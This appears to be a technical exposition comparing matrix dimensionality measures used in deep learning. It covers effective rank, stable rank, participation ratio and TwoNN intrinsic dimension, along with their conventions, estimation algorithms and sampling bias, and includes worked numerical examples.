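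Most of the diagonal matrices that serve as counterexamples to the laws of rank for stable rank also do so for effective rank. Deleting the first column of diag(10, 1, 1, 1) raises the effective rank from 2.21 to 3. Multiplying diag(10, 1) by diag(1, 10) gives a matrix with effective rank 2, although each factor has an effective rank of only 1.36. Multiplying the running example by an invertible matrix can raise its effective rank from 3.36 to 4.

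Roy and Vetterli prove the sum law, erank(A + B) ≤ erank(A) + erank(B), for positive semi-definite matrices. Their argument amounts to first placing A and B in separate blocks of a larger matrix, where they share no directions. Because the exponential function is convex, the effective rank of this larger matrix is at most erank(A) + erank(B). Adding A and B lets their directions overlap, which can only concentrate the eigenvalues, so A + B has at most the entropy of the block matrix.

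They left open whether the law holds for arbitrary matrices, but a counterexample shows that it does not. The matrices diag(100, 1, 1, 1) and diag(−100, 1, 1, 1) each have an effective rank of 1.18, but the large entries cancel in their sum, diag(0, 2, 2, 2), which has an effective rank of 3. Therefore, as with stable rank, the effective ranks of a weight matrix before and after training do not bound the effective rank of the change.

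### Rényi entropies and the stable-rank family

Shannon entropy belongs to a family that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. For weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to one, the Rényi entropy of order q is

H_q = log(w₁^q + w₂^q + …) / (1 − q).

At q = 0, every non-zero weight contributes 1 to the sum, so H₀ is the logarithm of the rank. As q approaches 1, H_q approaches the Shannon entropy. At q = 2, exp(H₂) is 1/(w₁² + w₂² + …). As q goes to infinity, the largest weight, w₁, dominates the sum and H_q approaches the min-entropy, −log w₁.

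The p-stable rank of Ipsen and Saibaba is the exponential of a min-entropy. Rescale the p-th powers of the singular values to sum to one, so that wᵢ = σᵢᵖ/(σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + …). The largest weight is then

w₁ = σ₁ᵖ / (σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + …) = 1/srₚ,

and so exp(H_∞) = 1/w₁ = srₚ. With p = 2 this is stable rank, an identity that *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) uses to analyse a limit on the growth of the largest singular value during training.

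With squared singular values as the weights, order 2 gives the participation ratio:

PR = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …).

For centred features, the participation ratio (PR) is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. The name comes from physics, where the reciprocal of this ratio distinguishes a wave spread over a whole material from one confined to a few sites. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) relates the ratio to the unevenness of the spectrum. If r is the rank and c is the standard deviation of the non-zero squared singular values divided by their mean, then PR = r/(1 + c²). In the running example c² is 1.26, so the participation ratio is 4/2.26 = 1.77.

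The participation ratio also takes little computation, because it can be calculated without finding the singular values of Z. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries of Z, and the sum of their fourth powers equals the sum of the squared entries of ZᵀZ. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026), which concerns small trainable additions to a network's weights, uses this shortcut.

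The measures built from squared singular values always fall in the same order:

stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ effective rank ≤ rank.

Each of the four measures is the reciprocal of an average of the weights, in which each weight counts in proportion to its size. The average is the harmonic mean for the rank, the geometric mean for the effective rank, the arithmetic mean for the participation ratio, and the maximum for the stable rank. The harmonic mean is at most the geometric mean, which is at most the arithmetic mean, which is at most the maximum. In the running example, the four averages are 0.25, 0.44, 0.57 and 0.73.

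| Order | Measure, when computed from squares | From singular values 4, 2, 1, 1 | From their squares 16, 4, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rank | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Effective rank | 3.36 | 2.28 |
| 2 | Participation ratio | 2.91 | 1.77 |
| ∞ | Stable rank | 2 | 1.375 |

Squaring the singular values widens the gap between large and small ones, so values in the last column never exceed those in the column before it. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (Thépaut and Verzelen, 2021) describes both columns with one formula, which contains only ratios of Schatten norms except at order 1. The formula also covers both meanings of "p-stable rank". Ipsen and Saibaba fix the order at infinity and vary the power of the singular values, while Naor and Youssef fix the power at 2 and vary the order, which is p/2 in their notation.

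### How far the measures can differ

*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) observes that the participation ratio and effective rank coincide when some eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and concludes that the two describe dimensionality similarly. This conclusion is reasonable for spectra with a clear cutoff, but not for spectra with a long tail. Suppose one direction carries half of a matrix's squared Frobenius norm and 10,000 others share the rest equally. The stable rank is 2 and the participation ratio is about 4, but the effective rank computed from squared singular values is 200. The participation ratio can never exceed the square of the stable rank, because the sum of the squared shares is at least the square of the largest share. Effective rank has no such limit and would keep growing in this example as the number of weak directions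 increased.

Whether that is a strength depends on what the weak directions contain. Del Giudice recommends the Shannon version for general use and considers the min-entropy version too insensitive for most purposes. The recommendation suits personality questionnaires, Del Giudice's main example, which have a few dozen deliberately chosen variables. In a matrix with thousands of columns, much of the tail may be noise. The earlier 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with one singular value of 1 and 4,095 of 0.01, has a stable rank of 1.41 and a participation ratio of 1.99. Its effective rank is 20 when computed from the squared singular values and about 3,760 when computed from the singular values themselves. The second figure follows Roy and Vetterli's definition and is more than 90% of the maximum, even though the matrix is nearly rank-one.

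Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, use both measures for this reason. They track the activations of small networks during training, and want to distinguish features that have collapsed onto a single direction from features that merely have one dominant direction. They count a collapse as full only if the stable rank ends at or below 1.05 and the effective rank ends at or below 1.5. Stable rank alone would not be enough, because with one singular value of 1 and 31 of 0.04, the stable rank is 1.05 but the effective rank is about 13.

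### Conventions that make published values incomparable

Papers that cite Roy and Vetterli differ in whether they square the singular values, whether they exponentiate the entropy, and whether they divide the result by its largest possible value.

In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) follow the original definition, except that they add a tiny constant to each normalized singular value. They apply it to the feature matrix of image networks trained without labels, and advise comparing values only between runs of the same training method. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) also exponentiate the entropy, but compute it from squared singular values. For a weight matrix M, this is the von Neumann entropy of MMᵀ/tr(MMᵀ), which physicists use to measure how mixed a quantum state is. A projection onto k dimensions has an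 effective rank of k whether or not the singular values are squared, so a test on such matrices would not reveal the difference.

Huh and colleagues leave out the exponential and report the entropy itself as "effective rank". Most of their values lie roughly between 1 and 2.5, which correspond to between 3 and 12 equally used directions. A reader could mistake these values for counts and think that the networks use only one or two directions. A fall of 0.7 in the entropy halves the count. They compute the entropy from the eigenvalues of a Gram matrix of cosines, which are already squared singular values, though their formula doesn't show the squaring. When they apply the same formula to a weight matrix, they don't square the singular values.

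In *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction*, Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) compute the entropy from squared singular values and divide it by log d, where d is the number of singular values. The result lies between 0 and 1, but it is not the fraction of directions in use. With 1,024 singular values, a normalised entropy of 0.9 corresponds to an effective rank of 512, and 0.5 corresponds to 32, or about 3% of the directions.

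Other papers use "effective rank" for measures of order 2. *Differential Functionalism* uses it for the participation ratio, which *BenchScope* (2026), a study of how many independent abilities a set of AI benchmarks measures, abbreviates as ED. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) also uses order 2, to avoid the logarithm, but defines its "erank" for a positive semi-definite matrix and does not square that matrix's singular values. Applied to ZᵀZ, this formula gives the participation ratio of Z. For a positive semi-definite matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, it gives 2.91, while the participation ratio of the same matrix is 1.77.

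The table shows the result of each convention for the running example and for the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with one large singular value and a weak tail. It omits the row rescaling used by Huh and colleagues and the small constant in RankMe.

| Source | Name in the source | Weights from | Reported value | Running example | Matrix with weak tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and Vetterli | Effective rank | σᵢ | exp(H₁) | 3.36 | 3,760 |
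| Garrido and colleagues | RankMe | σᵢ | exp(H₁) | 3.36 | 3,760 |
| Morwani and colleagues | Effective rank | σᵢ² | exp(H₁) | 2.28 | 20 |
| Huh and colleagues, for features | Effective rank | σᵢ² | H₁ | 0.82 | 3.02 |
| Azad and colleagues | Normalised spectral entropy | σᵢ² | H₁/log d | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| *Differential Functionalism* | Effective rank | σᵢ² | exp(H₂) | 1.77 | 1.99 |

Exponentiating the entropy or dividing it by log d rescales the values but keeps matrices of the same size in the same order. Squaring the singular values can reverse that order. For example, a matrix with 100 equal singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of 100 under every exponentiated convention. This is far below the effective rank of the matrix with the weak tail by Roy and Vetterli's formula, but well above it by Morwani and colleagues' formula. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022)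 mentions squaring the singular values only in passing as an option, but whether to square them can matter more than whether to use effective rank or the participation ratio.

### A test on power-law spectra

Before comparing 260 trained vision models, Arputharaj and colleagues tested how the effective rank computed from singular values (RankMe) and the stable rank (NE Sum) respond to spectra of known shape. They generated covariance eigenvalues proportional to i^(−α) for i = 1 to d, with α between −2 and 2 and d between 100 and 5,000 features. The spectrum is flat when α = 0 and falls steeply from the first eigenvalue when α is positive. When α is negative, the sorted spectrum is nearly flat at first and drops sharply at the end.

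Both measures peaked at α = 0, but stable rank fell much more steeply on either side. The table shows the size of this difference, calculated from the formulas, with each measure divided by d so that a flat spectrum gives 1.

| α | Effective rank / d, d = 100 | Effective rank / d, d = 5,000 | Stable rank / d, d = 100 | Stable rank / d, d = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
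| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.052 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.0003 |

With 5,000 features, moving α from 0 to 0.1 cuts the stable rank by more than half and the effective rank by about a tenth of a percent. Entropy has a smooth maximum at the flat spectrum, so small departures from it barely change the effective rank. Stable rank divides by the largest eigenvalue, so it falls as soon as one eigenvalue rises above the others. Raising one of 1,000 equal eigenvalues by 10% lowers the stable rank by 9% and the effective rank by about one part in a million.

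The measures also scale differently with the number of features, d. Arputharaj and colleagues found that both grow in proportion to d when α ≤ 0, so dividing by d makes networks of different widths comparable. When α > 0, both grow more slowly than d, so dividing by d penalises wider networks. In the table, this penalty is far heavier for stable rank. At α = 1, going from 100 to 5,000 features lowers effective rank per feature by about a tenth and stable rank per feature by a factor of 28. At α = 2, stable rank stays below 1.65 however many features there are, while effective rank rises from 40 to 487.

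Arputharaj and colleagues plotted the spectra of real vision networks with 1,000 to 1,024 features and found that they closely resembled the spectra with negative exponents. As α goes from 0 to −2, effective rank falls only from 100% to about 82% of the number of features, while stable rank falls from 100% to about 33%. For networks with such spectra, a small difference in effective rank can therefore reflect a large difference in the shape of the spectrum.

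## The dimension of a curved set of features

The manifold dimension of a curved set of features, the number of coordinates needed to describe the set locally, can be far below its stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank.

An extreme case is the closed curve with the 100 features

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t),

where t runs from 0 to 2π. A single number, t, locates any point on the curve, so its manifold dimension is 1. But if the values of t are evenly spread, every feature has mean 0 and variance 1/2, and no two features are correlated. The covariance matrix is half the identity, so the rank, effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank are all 100, the maximum for 100 features.

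The disagreement arises because the covariance matrix averages over the whole curve, and different pieces of the curve point in different directions. A short enough piece is nearly straight, so its centred features alone would have an effective rank close to 1. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), a neuroscience review, calls the local quantity intrinsic dimensionality and the global one embedding dimensionality.

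Measuring manifold dimension therefore requires local information, such as how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. In a d-dimensional set, the number of points within a small distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling r doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a surface.

### The TwoNN estimator

The most common estimator in studies of neural networks is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, it uses only the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest.

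Suppose that the data around a point fill a d-dimensional region with constant density ρ. A ball of radius r has volume ωr^d, where ω depends only on d. Let v₁ = ωr₁^d be the volume of the ball that just reaches the nearest neighbour, and let v₂ = ω(r₂^d − r₁^d) be the volume of the shell between the first neighbour and the second. For points scattered at random, these two volumes are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, P(v > x) = e^(−ρx). Their ratio then satisfies

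P(v₂/v₁ > x) = 1/(1 + x),

which no longer contains ρ. Now let μ = r₂/r₁. Since v₂/v₁ = μ^d − 1, the ratio μ exceeds x exactly when v₂/v₁ exceeds x^d − 1, so

P(μ > x) = x^(−d) for x ≥ 1.

This is a Pareto law whose only unknown is the dimension d. Half of the points should have a ratio above 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface and 1.035 in 20 dimensions.

The density of the Pareto law is d·μ^(−d−1). For N ratios treated as independent, the logarithm of the likelihood is therefore

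N log d − (d + 1)(log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N).

Its derivative with respect to d is N/d minus the sum of the logarithms, and setting this to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate

d̂ = N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N).

Facco and colleagues themselves estimated d as the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms. The two methods agree for large samples.

For a worked example, take five points on a line at positions 0, 1, 4, 6 and 12.

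| Position | r₁ | r₂ | μ = r₂/r₁ | log μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.099 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.916 |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | 1.333 | 0.288 |

The logarithms add up to 4.094, so the estimate is 5/4.094 = 1.22. Gently bending the line inside a space with thousands of features would hardly change the distances or, therefore, the estimate. For independent ratios, the maximum-likelihood estimate is too high on average by a factor of N/(N − 1). Replacing N with N − 1 corrects this and gives 0.98, though the result is this close to 1 partly by luck. With five independent ratios, the standard deviation of the corrected estimate is 58% of the true dimension, compared with about 2% for 2,000 ratios.

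The ratios in the example are not independent, since the points at 0 and 1 are each other's nearest neighbours. Using only non-overlapping groups of three points would remove the problem, but Facco and colleagues found that this makes little difference in practice.

### Scale, noise and high dimensions

TwoNN assumes roughly constant density and a roughly flat surface only out to each point's second neighbour, so it can handle strongly curved data. Facco and colleagues obtained an estimate of 2.01 from 2,500 points on a "Swiss roll", a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. Outliers cause more trouble than curvature does. In a 20-dimensional sample with a few very distant points, the estimate was 6.05, and it rose to 22.16 when the researchers discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios. They adopted this trimming as standard.

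The estimate also depends on the distance between neighbours. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to 50,000 points on a plane. Samples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of 2, because the gaps between neighbours were much larger than the noise. In larger samples, neighbours were close enough for the noise to raise the estimate. Facco and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant. Gride, the estimator in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021), is less sensitive to noise because it compares more distant neighbours.

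High dimensions are harder to estimate because the points in any realistic sample have no close neighbours. If N points fill a ball of radius 1, the distance from the centre to the nearest point is roughly N^(−1/d). For 2,000 points, this distance is 0.02 in two dimensions, 0.68 in 20 and 0.93 in 100. Halving it in 20 dimensions would take about a million times as many points. Neighbourhoods this large inflate the distance ratios and so lower the estimate, as Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) explain in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*. Small errors in the ratios also matter more in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions the median ratio should be 1.007, and a median of 1.014 would halve the estimate.

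In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) found TwoNN accurate below about 20 dimensions. They described its underestimation as moderate and advised treating higher values as lower bounds. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the bias grows drastically as the true dimension increases, so "moderate" was too optimistic for the hundreds or thousands of dimensions that modern features might have.

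### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets, all trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They took 500 images from each of seven categories and estimated the dimension of each category's features at successive layers. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the dimension rose to a peak of 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, then fell to roughly ten at the output.

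They next estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer from about 2,000 training images from all categories. It ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to 25 in AlexNet, although these layers had between 512 and 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension did better on test images. The dimension had a correlation of 0.94 with the top-5 error, which is how often the correct label is missing from a network's five best guesses. That is high for a measure that uses no test labels, but 14 networks from three families are a small sample, and they differ in much besides dimension. In a more varied set of 260 vision models, Arputharaj and colleagues found that manifold dimension was the most reliable of the label-free predictors they compared, though its reliability depended on the architecture and training objective.

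In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18, while covering 90% of the variance took about 200 principal directions. Ansuini and colleagues then generated Gaussian data with the same covariance matrix as the real features, so every spectral measure of the covariance is the same for both sets. Yet the TwoNN estimate for the Gaussian data was much higher and kept growing with the sample size. The low estimate for the real features therefore reflects structure that the covariance matrix does not capture, such as curvature or clustering.

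Two further comparisons linked the profile to learning. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the dimension stayed nearly flat across layers. A small network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels fitted its training data perfectly, but the dimension grew in its later layers instead of falling.

### What the rise can and cannot mean

The early rise cannot be a rise in manifold dimension. Most layers are Lipschitz maps, meaning they stretch the distance between any two inputs by at most some fixed factor L. All the points within distance r of an input therefore end up within distance Lr of its image, so the ball around the image holds at least as many points as the ball around the input. The number of points then cannot shrink any faster as r goes to zero, and the exponent d cannot increase. Schulte and Rügamer prove this for networks built from such layers. Standard self-attention,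 the operation by which transformers combine information from different words, is not Lipschitz in general, but it is when its inputs are bounded. In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) had already pointed out the contradiction and attributed it to errors in the estimator.

The theorem concerns vanishingly small distances, but TwoNN uses the distances in a finite sample, which a layer can easily change. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that multiplying one coordinate by a large factor makes the data look like a line, although the manifold dimension is unchanged. A later layer that undoes the stretching will appear to raise the dimension. Ansuini and colleagues produced this effect by adding a random amount of brightness to each image of a digit. The estimated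 dimension of the images fell from about 13 to 3. In a network trained on the altered images, the estimated dimension rose and then fell across the layers, which it had not done with the original images.

Schulte and Rügamer found the same pattern, with a different cause, in three language models with seven to eight billion weights. In the models' features for 10,000 text prompts, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers. If r₁ and r₂ grow from 10 and 11 to 100 and 101, their ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.01 and the estimated dimension rises about tenfold. Strictly speaking, the manifold dimension of these features is zero at every layer, because a language model's possible inputs are discrete sequences of tokens.

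The estimates also rose and fell with the spectral entropy of the features, in both language models and image networks. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are better read as measuring how widely variance is spread over linear directions. A short calculation for a Gaussian cloud supports this reading. If the variances along the principal directions are λ₁, λ₂, …, the squared distance between two random points has mean 2Σλᵢ and variance 8Σλᵢ². A cloud with equal variance in n directions has the same ratio of mean to standard deviation for this squared distance when n = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², the participation ratio. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, also starts from TwoNN and Gaussian clouds and arrives at a dimension that depends only on the spectrum. But real features are not Gaussian, and the comparison in VGG-16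 shows how much that can matter. The spectrum may explain much of how the estimate changes from layer to layer without determining its value.

Huang and colleagues also found this rise and fall in AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets, using three different estimators. One estimator corrects for high-dimensional bias by comparing the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated data of known dimension. The height of the peak is much less certain. In the layers where this estimator gave its highest values, 115 to 248 dimensions, a version that also matched the average angle gave 17 to 37. The lower figures are probably less accurate, because in a simulation with 70 true dimensions and feature vectors of varying length, a closely related method gave 23 when it matched the average angle and 67 when it ignored that angle.

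### Regularisation and the last layer

Brown and colleagues changed the dimension by varying how they trained the networks, whereas Ansuini and colleagues compared finished networks. They trained a ResNet-18 many times on two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They regularised the networks with different amounts of either weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. All the networks classified their training images perfectly. Stronger regularisation lowered the TwoNN dimension of the last layer on validation images, which the networks had not trained on.

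However, a lower dimension was not always better. Soon after regularisation passed the strength that gave the best validation accuracy, the peak dimension in the early layers fell sharply and accuracy fell too, while the last-layer dimension kept decreasing. The most accurate networks had a high dimension in the early layers and a low one in the last layer. Brown and colleagues suggest that excessive regularisation stops the early layers from extracting sufficiently varied features. The experiment cannot establish this, because weight decay and dropout change many properties of a network at once.

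Brown and colleagues also studied grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. The last-layer dimension of small transformers dropped suddenly as they began to generalise, in some runs after a brief spike. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reports a similar temporary peak in effective rank.

### The dimension of a random subspace

"Intrinsic dimension" has another meaning in deep learning, unrelated to features. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, use it for the smallest number of random directions in weight space to which training can be restricted and still succeed. "Random-subspace dimension" is a less confusing name.

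To measure it, they freeze a network's random starting weights θ₀ and write the weights as θ₀ + Pz, where P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of numbers. Training adjusts only z. They repeat this with longer lists until the network reaches 90% of the accuracy of normal training. A network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits needed only about 750 numbers in z.

The result suggests that solutions are plentiful, since a small random slice through weight space is likely to come close to one. It does not imply that the weight matrices are low-rank, because even a single random direction in weight space generally changes every weight matrix by a full-rank matrix.

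## Estimating the measures from real networks

### Power iteration and the cost of stable rank

Stable rank is cheap to compute because it depends on only two properties of a matrix A. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared entries, which takes one pass over the matrix. Power iteration gives the largest singular value:

1. Draw a random vector with one entry for each column of A.
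2. Divide the vector by its length to get a unit vector q.
3. Compute Aq. Its squared length is the current estimate of σ₁².
4. Multiply Aq by Aᵀ and return to step 2 with the result.

Each round multiplies the vector's component along the i-th principal direction by σᵢ², so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates. In the running example, with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, suppose the starting vector is (1, 1, 1, 1).

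| Completed rounds | Estimate of σ₁² | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 15.19 | 1.448 |
| 2 | 15.95 | 1.379 |
| 3 | 15.997 | 1.3753 |
| Exact | 16 | 1.375 |

The estimate of σ₁² approaches the true value from below, because A stretches no unit vector by more than σ₁, so stopping early overstates stable rank. For a matrix with n columns, *Randomized matrix computations* (2024) bounds the expected relative error in σ₁² after t rounds by √(2n)·(σ₂/σ₁)^(2t). With 4,096 columns and σ₂² equal to half of σ₁², this is below 0.01% after 20 rounds. The bound is useless when σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal, but the estimate can still be accurate, because a vector between the two singular directions gives nearly the right singular value. A second bound, (1 + log √(2n) + log t)/t, holds for every matrix. For 4,096 columns, it is about 10% after 100 rounds and 1.2% after 1,000.

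Power iteration should start from a random vector because any fixed choice could be perpendicular to the strongest direction of some matrix. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) say in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* that no known deterministic method comes close to the speed of power iteration with a random start.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 100 rounds take about 3.4 billion multiplications. The computation time for a full singular value decomposition of an n × d matrix, with n ≥ d, grows as nd², according to *A Note On Estimating the Spectral Norm of A Matrix Efficiently* (2011). For the matrix above, nd² is about 69 billion, before a constant factor.

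Some matrices, such as a network's Jacobian, are too large to write down but easy to multiply by a vector. The Jacobian describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. If A is such a matrix, with singular values σᵢ, and x has independent standard normal entries, then the squared length of Ax has mean Σσᵢ² and variance 2Σσᵢ⁴. The average over several random vectors therefore estimates the numerator of stable rank, and twice the squared mean divided by the variance estimates the participation ratio. With random entries of ±1 instead, the relative variance of an average over s vectors is at most 2/(s × stable rank). For a matrix with a stable rank of 50, 16 vectors give the numerator to within about 5%.

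### Approximating the entropy

Spectral entropy depends on every singular value, so the direct way to compute it is a full decomposition, which is practical for most layers. With N inputs and far fewer features d, the number of operations grows as Nd², as Arputharaj and colleagues note. For 50,000 inputs and 1,024 features, this is about 52 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. Forming the covariance matrix squares the singular values, so in single precision, rounding error obscures those below a few ten-thousandths of the largest. If effective rank is computed from unsquared singular values, decomposing the centred feature matrix directly is safer.

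Approximation becomes worthwhile for Jacobians, for Gram matrices of very many inputs, or for measuring many layers repeatedly during training. To compute the entropy from squared singular values, divide AᵀA by its trace. The resulting n × n matrix B has eigenvalues pᵢ that add up to one. Benzi, Rinelli and Simunec (2022), in *Computation of the von Neumann entropy of large matrices via trace estimators*, write the entropy as the trace of −B log B, which is the sum of f(pᵢ) for f(x) = −x log x. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates such sums without finding the eigenvalues of B:

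1. Draw a random vector with entries of ±1.
2. Run k steps of the Lanczos method. Each step multiplies the latest vector by B and removes its overlap with the earlier ones. The result is a small k × k matrix T.
3. Find the eigenvalues θ₁, …, θₖ of T and the squared first entries w₁, …, wₖ of its unit eigenvectors.
4. Compute n·(w₁f(θ₁) + … + wₖf(θₖ)).
5. Average the results over s random vectors, and exponentiate the average to get the effective rank.

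The method has two sources of error. The error from the random vectors shrinks only as 1/√s, as *Make the most of what you have* (2025) points out. The error from the Lanczos steps depends on how well a polynomial of degree below 2k can approximate f. The slope of −x log x becomes infinite at zero, so polynomials approximate it poorly near zero, where many networks have a long tail of small eigenvalues.

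Known guarantees are conservative. For the related Rényi entropies, *Computationally Efficient Approximations for Matrix-based Renyi's Entropy* (2021) uses a theorem that requires (24/ε²)·log(2/η) random vectors for a relative error of ε with failure probability η. An error of 10% with 95% confidence would take about 8,900 vectors, more than most layers have features. The required number of Lanczos steps also grows with the square root of the condition number. But the variance bound for random signs implies that 20 vectors keep the standard error from random sampling below 1% if −B log B has a matrix intrinsic dimension of 1,000.

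Exponentiating magnifies whatever error remains. If the entropy is 5 and the estimate is 2% too high, the effective rank is 10.5% too high.

Roy and Vetterli's version uses unsquared singular values and requires two sums, S = Σσᵢ and Σσᵢ log σᵢ. The entropy is log S − (Σσᵢ log σᵢ)/S. Both sums are functions of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, so the same Lanczos runs can estimate both.

### Convolution kernels and feature maps

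The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-way table, with one k × k kernel for each pair of input and output channels. Computing singular values requires turning this table into a matrix. The usual choice puts all the weights of each output channel in one row. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 kernels then becomes a 64 × 576 matrix, which acts on one flattened patch of the input at a time. Another choice gives each output channel three rows and each input channel three columns, which produces a 192 × 192 matrix for the same layer. A third choice is the matrix of the linear map from the whole input image to the whole output image.

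These choices can give very different results. A single-channel 3 × 3 kernel with 1 at its centre and zeros elsewhere leaves an image unchanged. The usual flattening turns it into a 1 × 9 matrix with a stable rank of 1, the same stable rank as any other non-zero single-channel kernel flattened this way. The full map on a 32 × 32 image is the identity, with a stable rank of 1,024. Measuring the full map doesn't require writing it out, because power iteration only applies the convolution and its transpose.

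Convolutional features also need to be flattened into a matrix. A researcher can give each image one long row, give each position in the image its own row, or average over positions first. Averaging discards variation within an image. Giving each position its own row keeps that variation, but positions in the same image are correlated, so a million positions from 1,000 images carry less information than a million independent samples. Researchers face a similar choice with language models, where they can use all tokens, an average over tokens, or only the last token.

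### Sampling error

A feature matrix covers only a sample of the inputs a network could receive. Ipsen and Saibaba show that, for samples from a Gaussian distribution, about intdim/ε² samples are enough to estimate the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor, where intdim is its intrinsic dimension. The expected error, measured by its largest singular value, is then at most a fraction ε of the covariance matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the intrinsic dimension is 10 and ε = 0.1, roughly 1,000 samples are enough, whether the layer has 100 features or 100,000.

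This accuracy is enough for stable rank, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue and the total variance. It may not be enough for effective rank, because an error of 10% of the largest eigenvalue can be bigger than every eigenvalue in the tail.

Even the largest eigenvalue is hard to estimate when the spectrum is flat. If 1,000 independent features each have variance 1, the true covariance matrix is the identity, so every measure should be 1,000. According to *SCOPE* (2025), however, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread between (1 − √c)² and (1 + √c)², where c is the number of features divided by the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, c = 1, so the eigenvalues range from 0 to 4. Their mean is still about 1, so the stable rank is 1,000/4 = 250. The mean of their squares is 1 + c = 2, so the participation ratio is 1,000²/2,000 = 500.

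The table gives approximate values for other sample sizes, calculated from the same limiting distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law.

| Samples | Effective rank, from σᵢ | Effective rank, from σᵢ² | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 95 | 91 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 805 | 607 | 500 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 987 | 951 | 909 | 577 |
| 100,000 | 999 | 995 | 990 | 826 |
| True value | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

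With 100 samples, no measure can exceed 100, so the first row mostly reflects the sample size. Stable rank has the largest bias in every row and is still 17% too low with 100 samples per feature.

A spectrum with one dominant direction reverses this. In the earlier example, where one direction carries half of the total and 10,000 others share the rest, 1,000 samples give a stable rank close to the true value of 2. The effective rank computed from squared singular values, however, is about 62 instead of 200. The most reliable measure therefore depends on the spectrum, which the researcher is trying to estimate.

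### Correcting the bias

In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) derive an approximate law for the participation ratio of P inputs and Q units drawn from much larger populations:

1/(measured value) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true value).

The law assumes that inputs have similar feature lengths, that units do too, and that all three numbers are large. It predicts a measured value of about 29 when the true value is 50, with 200 inputs and 100 units. The 1/Q term applies only if the recorded units are a sample from a larger population, as in brain recordings. In an artificial network, a researcher can usually record every unit. Without the 1/Q term, the law gives 500 for the case of 1,000 samples and 1,000 features.

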